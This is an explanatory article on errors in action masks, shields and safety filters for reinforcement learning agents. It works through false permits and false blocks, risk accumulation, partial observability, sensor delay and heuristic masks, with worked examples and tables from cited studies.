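# Errors in action masks and other hard feasibility filters

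## What an action mask is, and the two ways it can be wrong

An action mask is a function that marks each action available to a decision-making program as allowed or blocked before the program chooses. Masks restrict game programs to legal moves, keep robots away from obstacles, and make language models follow the grammar of a file format. Researchers in formal verification call related filters shields, and control engineers call them safety filters. In all of them, a separate feasibility model, rather than the learned program, determines what is possible or safe. The feasibility model may be a set of rules, a simulator, a formal model or a trained classifier, and any errors in it carry over to the filter.

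### The decision problem and the mask

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a board or the readings of a robot's joints. It picks an action, then receives a new state and a number called the reward. A Markov decision process defines such a problem by its states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives each action a probability in each state. It looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually counting later rewards for less.

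The textbook Markov decision process allows every action in every state, which real problems rarely do. A neural network has a fixed number of outputs, one per action, and cannot drop an output in states where the action makes no sense. An action mask marks which actions are allowed in each state. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, write it as a function m(s, a) that equals 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 otherwise.

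The network outputs a score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. An action a with logit l(a) gets probability exp(l(a)) divided by the sum of exp(l(a′)) over all actions a′. To apply the mask, the program sets the logit of every blocked action to minus infinity before applying softmax. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the blocked actions get probability 0, and the probabilities of the other actions sum to 1 and keep the same ratios to each other. In an example from Stappert and colleagues, three actions with logits 1, 1 and 1 each have probability 1/3, and blocking the third changes the probabilities to 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

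The result would be the same if the third logit were 100. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but not a mask. *VAM* (2026), a chess study of reinforcement learning for language models, penalizes moves outside the mask, and the best policy gives those moves zero probability only in the limit as the penalty grows to infinity. The formula for updating the policy also uses the masked probabilities, so a mask error affects training as well as use.

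In some applications, working out the mask m is itself the bottleneck, as Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) point out in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*. Their example is civil engineering, where each action refines a building's design, and checking whether the refined design meets the project's constraints may take extensive simulation. Nobody can check every possible design in advance, so a designer must approximate the mask or let the agent discover it.

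### Before the choice or after it

A filter can act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods into three groups. Masking acts before the choice and leaves the agent only the allowed actions. Replacement acts after the choice. The filter checks the action the agent proposes and, if that action fails the check, replaces it with one drawn at random from the safe actions or supplied by a backup controller. Projection also acts after the choice, but it substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one.

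Masking requires the feasibility model to check every action in the current state, which is practical for a short list. Replacement requires it to check only the proposed action, but also needs one action already known to be safe. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which exists for motor commands but has no obvious counterpart for chess moves. Projection also moves every rejected proposal to the edge of the set of safe actions, as Krasowski and colleagues note. A policy that keeps proposing unsafe actions will so spend much of its time at the edge, where a small error in the model matters most.

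A pre-shield lists the allowed actions before the agent chooses, and a post-shield corrects a bad choice afterwards. An algorithm computes either kind from a formal safety requirement and a model of the environment. Control engineers use safety filters for a similar purpose. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the difference is that a shield works on a simplified model of the system with finitely many states, while a safety filter works on the original system, whose states are often continuous.

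Games have the simplest masks. In chess, the rules determine a finite list of legal moves in each position. The mask in *VAM* is a subset of that list, so a designer can also exclude some legal moves to steer what the agent tries.

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simple robotics mask that forbids driving forward or turning when a sensor reports an obstacle. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, use projection on a real robot arm. A learned model proposes each movement from camera images and a written instruction. The filter draws ellipsoids around the robot and the obstacle in the camera's view and computes the gap between them. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the movement nearest to the proposed one that keeps the gap from closing faster than a limit set by the gap's current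 size.

For a language model, the actions are tokens, the chunks of text it emits one at a time, and the mask removes tokens that can no longer lead to a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes this with the same masked softmax as above. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with sums that can contain parentheses. After "1", the mask allows "+", because "1+2" is a complete sum, and blocks ")", because no parenthesis is open. After "(1", it allows ")", because there is now a parenthesis to close.

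Language models that act through software tools, such as a calendar or a payment system, are often limited to a list of permitted tools. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that narrows this list to fit the user's request before the model sees it. If the user asks for a summary, the model sees only tools that read or reformat data, and it ordinarily cannot select any others. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the model first proposes a call, and a separate program then admits or denies it under a formal policy.

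### Computing a shield

An action may do no harm itself but lead to a state from which harm is unavoidable, so looking one step ahead is not enough to keep an agent safe. Shields handle this by working backwards from the unsafe states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in Communications of the ACM, explains the method with a delivery drone that must not hit a building in gusty wind. A smaller grid is enough to show every step of the method.

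The grid has columns 1 to 5 and rows A to D, with A in the south. A building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C, so a drone that reaches row D has cleared it. In each step the drone flies one cell north or east, but a wind from the southwest may carry it to the cell northeast of where it started instead. The method ignores how likely a gust is and assumes the wind always produces the worse outcome.

1. Mark the unsafe states, here the three building cells.
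2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a reply that leads to a marked state. This adds 4A, where a move north can end in 5B and a move east in 5A, and 4B, where a move north can end in 5C and a move east in 5B. Cell 4C stays unmarked, because a move north from there ends in 4D or 5D.
3. Repeat with the larger set. This adds 3A, where a move north can end in 4B and a move east in 4A.
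4. Repeat until nothing changes. Here the next round adds nothing: from 2A, for example, a move north ends in 2B or 3B, and both are unmarked.
5. The unmarked states form the winning region. In each of them, allow only the actions whose every outcome stays inside the region.

The result is a complete mask. N and E stand for the moves that it allows:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
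|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |
| C | N, E | N, E | N, E | N | building |
| B | N, E | N, E | N | dangerous | building |
| A | N, E | N | dangerous | dangerous | building |

A one-step check would allow both moves from cell 3A, since neither can hit the building immediately. With the backward pass, the shield blocks the move east from 2A, so the drone never enters 3A. Computation time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions in the model, but a realistic model can have a very large number of both.

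Later sections cover two refinements. A probabilistic shield allows a small, stated risk instead of assuming the worst wind, and a fallback specifies what to do if the drone ends up in a dangerous cell, where no action qualifies.

### False permits and false blocks

The table is correct for the wind and the building in the model. Suppose the designer forgot the wind. Then a move north from 4A leads only to 4B, the backward pass finds no dangerous cells, and the mask allows that move. In the real wind the drone can land in 5B and crash. Now suppose the model includes the wind but the real site is sheltered. The mask still blocks the move east from 2A, although the drone could safely go to 3A and then straight north. These are the two possible errors:

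| | Valid and safe in the real environment | Invalid or unsafe in the real environment |
|---|---|---|
| Mask allows the action | correct permit | false permit |
| Mask blocks the action | false block | correct block |

Each field has its own terms for avoiding these two errors. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, an early statement of the approach, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) require a shield to satisfy correctness and minimum interference. Oh and colleagues call a safety filter perfect if its output is always safe and it leaves every safe proposal unchanged. For token masks, Bhat and colleagues call a checker sound if every token it allows can still lead to a valid output, and complete if it allows every such token. In *JSONSchemaBench*, a benchmark of software that makes language models follow a data format, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) use "true coverage" to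 mean that a tool permits all compliant outputs and rejects all others. They add that sampling can't establish this because there are infinitely many possible outputs.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. For example, a designer who is unsure of the wind can assume a stronger one, which removes false permits but adds false blocks. Provably safe methods accept this tradeoff deliberately. In the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, the check may classify a safe action as unsafe but must never do the reverse. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) says the filter should refuse as few safe proposals as it can, subject to a chosen limit on the probability of accepting a proposal that leaves the safe set.

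Both errors turn up in working software, even where the rules are fully written down. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and colleagues, which reported that some optimised engines for token masks let through text outside the grammar, while others masked tokens that should have stayed available. Bhat and colleagues then took a published algorithm designed to avoid such faults and tried to prove it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The attempt exposed a false permit, a bug that could let the model end its output partway through a symbol. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for tool-using language models, accepts false blocks by design. It sorts tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions, such as "get" or "send", and denies any tool it cannot classify, so it blocks harmless tools with unfamiliar verbs.

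### Impossible, unsafe or unwise

Designers block actions for different reasons, and what counts as an error depends on the reason. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) lists the usual targets of a mask as actions that are irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe. A finished mask marks all three kinds with a zero, so they look the same.

If the mask encodes what is impossible, it can be checked by trying actions in the environment. A game server rejects an illegal move, and a parser rejects a malformed file. Reboul and colleagues base their theory on this feedback. Each attempt reveals exactly whether the action was valid, so a sensible learner never needs to repeat a mistake. A false permit is therefore usually discovered quickly and often wastes only the attempt. A false block is harder to notice because nobody sees what the blocked move would have done.

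Safety can't be checked as quickly. Moving east from 2A leads to a crash only two steps later, and only if the wind blows, so a false permit there can go unnoticed through many successful flights. Whether a move counts as safe also depends on what somebody has decided to call unsafe. For tool calls, *LEANGUARD* separates whether a call is well-formed from whether it is permitted. A refund request can have every field filled in correctly and still be forbidden, because permission may depend on earlier actions, what the user has been shown, or whether anyone authorised the refund.

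Other masks encode a designer's opinion. Stappert and colleagues describe an inventory rule that production should not exceed twice the previous period's demand. Producing more is possible and endangers nobody, so by the definitions above every block under this rule is a false block. For such a mask, it is more useful to ask whether the best policy needed any of the blocked actions. In their experiments, masks built from rules of thumb gave considerably better policies for scheduling a car factory's paint shop, but overly restrictive masks could lead to worse results.

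Stappert and colleagues also show how to combine masks, most simply by allowing an action only if every mask allows it. This is convenient for the programmer, but once a legal rule, a safety rule and a rule of thumb have merged into one array of zeros and ones, a reviewer can no longer tell which zeros to defend and which to relax. Keeping the component masks separate, with the reason for each, takes little effort.

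### A guarantee about the model

Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the model omits something relevant to safety, the shield cannot protect against it. In their example, a shield can ensure that the agent never reaches a state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the vision system recognised the object. The robot arm of Huang and colleagues can fail in the same way, because its filter keeps the arm clear of the ellipsoids, and an obstacle that the camera misses has no ellipsoid.

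To compute a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues set up a game between the agent and the environment, in which the agent wins whenever the environment does something the model rules out. They need this convention because no strategy can be correct in every conceivable environment, but it means the proof guarantees nothing once the real environment departs from the model. Token masks have a similar limit. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that an exact mask guarantees that any finished output fits the grammar, but not that the output will finish or that the program will be correct.

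A designer who uses a mask still has to specify what they want. Without a mask, the designer must express safety through the reward, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that a hand-written reward can overlook a detail, so that the agent learns unsafe behaviour that scores well. With a mask, the same oversight can occur in the feasibility model instead. Masks are attractive because the agent cannot take a blocked action, however high its reward. But if the designer has taken safety out of the reward because the mask handles it, an unsafe action that the mask wrongly permits carries no penalty either, so training gives the policy no incentive to avoid it.

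Tests in simulation can hide this. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides small grid worlds with slippery tiles and hostile agents, and software that generates the shield's model from the environment's definition. In its pursuit game, the shielded agent learned to avoid its adversary persistently, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught. Because the model matches the environment by construction, this result is good evidence that the shield computation works, but it doesn't show what happens when the model and environment differ. A mask taken from the environment's ground truth is an oracle mask, which is seldom available outside simulation.

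Researchers who work on shielding reasonably reply that safety rules are often much simpler to state than the whole task. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that however complex the learning algorithm, shielding against critical safety specifications "may be manageable". A self-driving car, for example, can be given short rules for staying in lane and stopping at red lights, and can learn how to drive smoothly and quickly to suit a particular passenger. The safety model can also leave out a great deal, such as the temperature and the delivery address in the drone example of Könighofer and colleagues.

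Alshiekh and colleagues give a clear example, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent must learn to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield doesn't require that information either, only the tank's capacity, the rule that the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and bounds on the flow. Water enters at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and leaves at 0 to 1 litres per second. Since three seconds of full inflow add 6 litres, the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

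The reply is convincing about the length of the rules but addresses the numbers in them less. If the pipe can actually deliver 3 litres per second, the shield will allow the valve to open at 93 litres, which can bring the tank to 102. Pranger and Könighofer, who build tools to make shields easy to use, write that constructing faithful models of the environment "remains a formidable challenge".

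## Writing the rules: how unsafe actions get through

A shield can permit a crash even when the computation behind it has no bugs. The designer may have left something out of the model, or limited each risk without limiting the total. The filter may also apply a correct rule to the wrong state because a sensor reading is ambiguous or old.

### A feature missing from the model

In the drone example, a model without the southwest wind contains no dangerous cells, and the mask blocks only the moves east from 4A, 4B and 4C, which end in the wall. Five cells get a more generous entry than they should:

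| Cell | Mask with the wind | Mask without it | Where an extra move can end in the real wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | N | N, E | 3A, dangerous |
| 3A | none | N, E | 4A or 4B, dangerous |
| 3B | N | N, E | 4B, dangerous |
| 4A | none | N | 5B, the building |
| 4B | none | N | 5C, the building |

Four of these six false permits allow moves that put the drone in danger without crashing it immediately, so the move that made a crash possible may come earlier than the last one before it.

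In one demonstration, Könighofer and colleagues give the wind a 5% chance of displacing the drone on each move. A drone flying north from 4A makes two moves on which a gust would push it into the building, so it crashes with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Ten test flights along this route would all succeed about 36% of the time, leaving the omission undetected.

Designers leave features out because a smaller model takes less computation to analyse. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, computed shields for the game Pac-Man and for warehouse robots, using models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. Much of the reduction came from dropping the rewards, which don't affect safety. They also predicted how the ghosts or the other robots would move by dividing the map into zones, such as near and far, and assuming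 that these adversaries behave the same way wherever in a zone the agent stands. This simplification is riskier because, if the exact position matters, the model averages dangerous and harmless cases together.

To guard against the wind, the designer only needs to record that a move may end in the cell to the northeast. Carr, Junges and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). If the requirement is only to avoid certain states, a shield remains correct as long as its model contains every transition that can happen. The probabilities don't matter, and extra transitions don't endanger safety, although they can make the shield block safe actions. If the agent must also be certain of reaching a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because the shield might otherwise rely on an escape route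 that doesn't exist.

Anyone applying the first result should work from the formal definition, because the sentence that introduces the theorem states the condition backwards. As worded there, the condition is that every transition in the model exists in reality. The drone model without wind meets that condition, because a move north from 4A can end in 4B in reality, but its shield is unsafe.

In practice, designers include the extra transitions by making pessimistic assumptions. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built shields for the driving simulator CARLA using deliberately high estimates of how fast cars accelerate and low estimates of how well they brake. Such assumptions cover quantities that the designer knows are uncertain, but not effects that nobody thought of, which may be discovered only by monitoring the system in operation.

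### Permitted risks that add up

Ruling out all risk can reduce an agent's reward. In the windy demonstration, a shield that allowed no risk sent the drone the long way round a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk within the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and the agent learned faster and collected more reward than with the strict shield or no shield. Designers therefore often allow a small probability of harm, but a test that looks reasonable at each step can let the risk over the whole run exceed the limit.

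Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that makes four moves. Action A is always safe, and action B causes a crash with probability 0.1. The total probability of a crash over the four moves must not exceed 0.1. Their shield allows an action if the agent could still keep within the limit by taking the safest actions afterwards. At the first move, B followed by three As carries a risk of exactly 0.1, so the shield allows B. If the agent survives, the shield allows B again at each later move, because the calculation covers only future risk. An agent that takes B every time crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344, more than three times the limit.

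The shield could instead keep a record of the risk already taken and allow B only once, which holds the total risk at 0.1. Könighofer and colleagues object that such shields are hard to compute and tend to be too strict, since they block actions because of earlier risks that caused no harm. Banning B altogether also works in this example, but elsewhere it can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist. Dividing the limit equally among the moves works much like a ban. Each of the four moves gets about 2.6%, so B is never allowed, and in a run of a thousand moves each would get about 0.01%. Könighofer and colleagues choose the rule without memory and acknowledge its downside.

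The shield of Jansen and colleagues also has no memory, and its threshold is relative. It allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action available, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so if the safest action carries a 40% risk, an action with an 80% risk passes. Jansen and colleagues had a good reason to use a relative threshold, because an absolute limit would block every action in states where all of them are dangerous. But the relative threshold does not limit the risk of a whole run.

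Recent tools still apply thresholds to single actions. Pranger and Könighofer use thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a task where the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. A hundred independent risks of 1% give a 63% chance of at least one failure, though whether an agent can take that many risks depends on the map.

### Shields that limit the total

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can solve this problem completely. An ideal shield would keep every agent within the risk limit and never overrule one that would have stayed within it anyway. When the limit is zero, the ordinary shield computed by the backward pass does both. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state problem in which no shield can do both.

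One example amounts to a coin toss. Heads takes the agent to one room and tails to another, and each room offers a safe action and a fatal one. The limit is a 50% risk of death. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both rooms always dies. After heads, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done after tails. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, the second agent dies. If it blocks the fatal action in either room, it overrules an agent that would have taken the fatal action only there and was therefore within the limit.

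A shield must therefore assume something about the branches it doesn't see. Heck and colleagues first try the two extremes. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent takes no avoidable risk on those branches. It adds up the avoidable risks the agent has taken, weighting each by the probability of getting that far, and blocks any risky action that would push the total past the limit. In the four-move example, it allows B once, because a second B would bring the total to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. In the coin toss, however, each fatal action adds only 0.5, so the shield allows both.

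The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent acts recklessly on the unseen branches, and it allows a risk only after the agent has acted carefully. In the four-move example, it forces A three times and then allows B on the last move. This shield always keeps the agent within the limit, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no risk.

Some shields between the extremes respect the limit but could not allow any further policy without breaking it. The coin toss has several, including one that allows the fatal action only after heads and one that allows it only after tails. Heck and colleagues work toward such a shield using records of what the agent has tried to do. They start with the zero-risk shield and go through the recorded choices in order, admitting each one if the worst policy the enlarged shield allows would still be within the limit. The order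 matters because admitting a useless choice early can leave too little risk for a useful one later.

The records can come from old logs, or the shield can grow while the agent runs. In the second case, the shield must change only between episodes. If it changed during an episode of the coin toss, it would admit the fatal action after heads in one run and after tails in another. Each admission would pass the check, but the third agent would always die.

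Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, two drone delivery tasks and a device that manages its battery power. The table gives results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard for safety. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the probability of reaching a bad state and the second is the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task and limit | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Threshold on each action | Built from logs | Updated between episodes |
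|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% | 10%, 20% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 5.0%, 85% | 4.7%, 84% |
| Drone, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Larger drone task, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% | 19.7%, 73% |

The threshold on each action often blocked either as much as the zero-risk shield or nothing. The last row is an exception, where the threshold gave lower risk and more freedom than the new shields. But the rule did not guarantee that outcome, and in the two middle rows it let the agent break the limit.

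The new shields need more computing resources, though not prohibitively more. They used up to 432 megabytes of memory, compared with at most about 10 for the zero-risk shield, and the version that updates between episodes still handled at least 700 checks per second. A variant that ignores the agent's history saves memory. It did about as well as the version built from logs in the power management task, but in the first drone task it allowed only 24% of actions, while the version built from logs allowed 66%. All these shields assume complete knowledge of the transition probabilities, so if B really fails with probability 0.2, the recorded total will be wrong.

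### Judging the wrong state

Even a correct mask protects the agent only if the filter tracks the agent's state correctly. Suppose the drone's mask accounts for wind, but the drone estimates its position from its commands alone, ignoring gusts. It starts in 2A and flies north. The filter records 2B, where the mask correctly allows a move east. If a gust has carried the drone to 3B instead, that move can take it to 4B, beside the building, where the next gust may cause a crash.

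The standard protection is to track every state consistent with the agent's actions and observations so far. After each action, the filter lists the states that could result and removes those that conflict with the new observation. It then allows an action only if the agent will still have a way to stay safe, whichever listed state is the true one and whatever it observes next. For the drone, the list after the first move contains 2B and 3B, and the filter allows only N. Checking the states one at a time is not enough. If one possible state requires a left turn and another a right turn, each has a safe action, but an agent that doesn't know which state it is in has no action that is safe in both.

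Carr and colleagues tested such shields in six grid tasks with hidden information. Without a shield, a standard learning algorithm broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes. With the shield, it never did. The shields didn't need the transition probabilities, but they had the correct transition graph, which lists the states that can follow each state.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) note in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* that a shielded agent may violate the specification if the graph is wrong. The filter uses the graph to update its list of possible states, so a missing transition can remove the true state from the list. The filter then checks actions only against the states still listed, and can allow one that is unsafe in the true state. Each update starts from the previous list, so the error can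 persist long after the missing transition occurred.

The method also slows down quickly as mazes get larger, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states. In the 2025 experiments, computing a shield took one second for a maze with 37 states and 6,314 seconds for one with 257. At 401 states, the computation ran out of time. Dividing that maze into overlapping parts, each with its own shield, brought the time down to 1,605 seconds.

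A list of possible states also gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) shows the effect on TaxiNet, a benchmark in which an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. The camera system misreads the aircraft's position often enough that almost any list contains states with conflicting requirements. The list-based shield could not guarantee safety from any starting point, and it blocked almost every run at the first step.

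Scarbro and Mangal weigh the possible states by probability instead. They use labelled images to estimate a range for how often the camera system makes each mistake. Their shield allows an action only if it is sufficiently likely to be safe under every probability that fits those ranges. They compared this shield with one that uses only the current reading and one that tracks a single best estimate. The table gives the results of 200 simulated runs of 20 steps each, with every shield set to its lowest failure rate. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action.

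| Shield for TaxiNet | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Single best estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Ranges of probabilities | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The ranges helped, but a quarter of the runs still failed. The formal guarantee is also weak over this distance, because small risks again accumulate. If the shield guarantees only that each action is safe with probability 0.95, the guaranteed probability that all 20 steps are safe is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

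The amount of information the camera provides seems to matter more than the choice of shield. In another of their benchmarks, balancing a pole on a cart, each reading almost identifies the state, and 97% to 99% of runs finished safely with every shield they could compute. Where possible, adding a sensor that removes the ambiguity may help more than finding a better way to reason about it. This still assumes that the readings are genuine, and an opponent who can falsify them may defeat any of these shields.

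### Old readings

An accurate reading can still describe the wrong state if the system has moved since the sensor took it. At 10 metres per second, a position that is 0.2 seconds old is off by 2 metres. Suppose a car at that speed can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. A filter that forces it to brake when the reported gap to a wall falls to 10 metres will act when the real gap is 8 metres. The car will hit the wall at about 4.5 metres per second, even though the filter uses the correct stopping distance.

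Cano Córdoba and colleagues adapt the backward pass to this problem. From the last state it received and the actions the agent has chosen since, their shield works out every state that could have resulted, whatever the other cars or pedestrians did in the meantime. It allows only actions that are safe in all of those states. The designer has to specify the longest possible delay, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real delay is longer.

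Tests of the method in CARLA used delays of up to three half-second steps. A car in the model can travel at 20 metres per second, so each step of delay can put its reported position off by 10 metres. As the delay grew, the shield made the car brake earlier at junctions and crossings. It also switched on and off several times in one approach, because it acted on worst cases that then didn't occur. The shielded car had no collisions in any of the junction scenarios tested. At the pedestrian crossing it never broke the safety rule, although rounding errors in the model occasionally left the shield with no action to allow.

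A separate experiment measured what this caution costs. A robot collected treasures in a grid while avoiding a child who chased it. Each figure is an average over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, using the version of the shield that picks replacement actions to keep the robot as many moves as possible from a collision:

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
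| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

A delay of three steps lowered the robot's score by 37%. The time needed to compute the shield also rose, from 0.8 to 119 seconds for the pedestrian crossing. None of these experiments included a shield that ignored the delay, so they show how the protection affects score and computing time but not how many accidents it prevents.

Control engineers usually handle delay by prediction. Many of their safety filters use a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) adds a predictor to such a filter, so the filter uses the expected state instead of the last measured one. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, recommends something similar for groups of learning agents,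 combining a state description that accounts for the delay with a safety filter applied afterward.

Prediction can help a filter enforce limits even when its model leaves out a delay. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, simulated a simple moving object whose commands took effect one step late. Neither the controller nor the filter modelled this delay, but the filter checked where the object would be several steps ahead if the command stayed the same. The object stayed within its position and speed limits as long as the filter looked further ahead than the delay lasted. A designer using this method needs a reliable upper bound on the delay, but not its exact length.

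## Writing the rules: how useful actions get blocked

A factory has one machine and two jobs. Job A is ready at minute 0 and takes 10 minutes. Job B is ready at minute 1 and takes 1 minute. The machine cannot interrupt a job once it starts. The designer of the scheduling program adds a mask that forbids the machine to stand idle while a job is waiting, so it must start A at once. A then finishes at minute 10 and B at minute 11. If the machine waited for B instead, B would finish at minute 2 and A at minute 12. The goal is to minimize the sum of the two finishing times, which is 21 with the mask and 14 if the machine can wait for B.

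The rule would be right for a factory whose only goal was to finish the last job as early as possible, since the last job ends at minute 11 with the mask and minute 12 without it. For this factory the rule is a false block, and training cannot correct it because the mask prevents the program from ever trying to wait.

### How much a false block can cost

How much a mask reduces the return depends on how much worse the best allowed action is than the best action overall. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with no mask. The gap in state s is the highest Q(s, a) over all actions minus the highest over the allowed ones. It is zero if the mask allows at least one best action.

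Now take a policy that always picks the allowed action with the highest Q. If it obeyed the mask for one step and then acted freely, it would lose the gap in the first state. If it obeyed for two steps, it would also lose the gap in the second state, multiplied by the discount factor γ, the number below 1 by which later rewards count for less. Continuing forever, the total loss is the sum of all the gaps along the way, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives

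loss = 1/(1 − γ) × average gap,

where the average runs over the states this policy visits, with the same weights. The best policy under the mask does at least as well as this one, so the mask cannot cost more than that.

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. Suppose the mask blocks the best action in 2% of visited states, and the best allowed action there is worth 0.5 less. The average gap is then 0.01, so the mask lowers the return by at most 1. The bound is the same for a mask that blocks the best action in only one visited state in 5,000, if the best allowed action there is worth 50 less. How often a mask blocks actions is therefore a poor measure of how much it lowers the return.

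The scheduling example has no discounting, so the gaps simply add up. There is one gap, of 7, at minute 0.

The bound can also overstate the loss, because a policy optimized with the mask in place can avoid routes that the mask blocks. Suppose a short route is worth 10 and a long one 8, but the mask blocks the last door on the short route, so that route earns nothing. The policy in the derivation still takes the short route and loses 10, whereas the best masked policy takes the long route and loses 2.

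### Rules of thumb as masks

The experiments by Stappert and colleagues include one case where masks did harm, an inventory control task, and two where they helped. At each step of the inventory task, the agent chooses how many units to reorder, in multiples of ten. Demand averages five units per step, and orders take either four steps or a random number of steps between one and eight to arrive. Storing a unit costs 1 per step, and each sale lost to empty stock costs either 1 or 4.

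The masks came from a standard rule that tops up the stock, counting orders already on the way, to a fixed level. That level was 18 units when a lost sale cost 1 and 25 when it cost 4. The interval mask allowed orders within ten units of the rule's answer, and the threshold mask allowed any order at least as large as that answer. The table gives the average cost per step:

| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Interval mask | Threshold mask |
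|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

When lost sales were cheap and deliveries unpredictable, the masks raised costs by 9% and 16%. When lost sales were expensive, both masks lowered costs, by between 2% and 5%. The topping-up rule approaches the optimal policy only as lost sales become very expensive. If losing a sale costs no more than storing one unit for one step, letting the stock run low can be cheaper, but the threshold mask forbids it. Rounding makes this worse, because when the agent has 17 units in stock or on order, one short of 18, the smallest order the threshold mask allows is ten.

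Stappert and colleagues trained one policy for each entry. Repeated training runs of the same method often give different results, so the differences of a few percent are weak evidence, though the 16% increase is harder to explain by chance.

Peak-load control gave the opposite result. Here the agent may switch off a company's air conditioning at most three times a day, for a quarter of an hour each time. It succeeds if consumption stays below 1.24 in every other quarter-hour of the day, and it learns whether it has succeeded only at the end. Before each decision it receives a forecast of the next quarter-hour's consumption, with some random error. The mask allows switching off only if the forecast reaches a threshold. The table shows the share of 100 test days on which the agent succeeded:

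| Standard deviation of the forecast error | No mask, or threshold of 0.20 to 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

An untrained agent that chooses at random uses up its three chances in about an hour and a half. Every day then ends in failure, so the agent has nothing to learn from. A strict mask saves the chances for the peaks.

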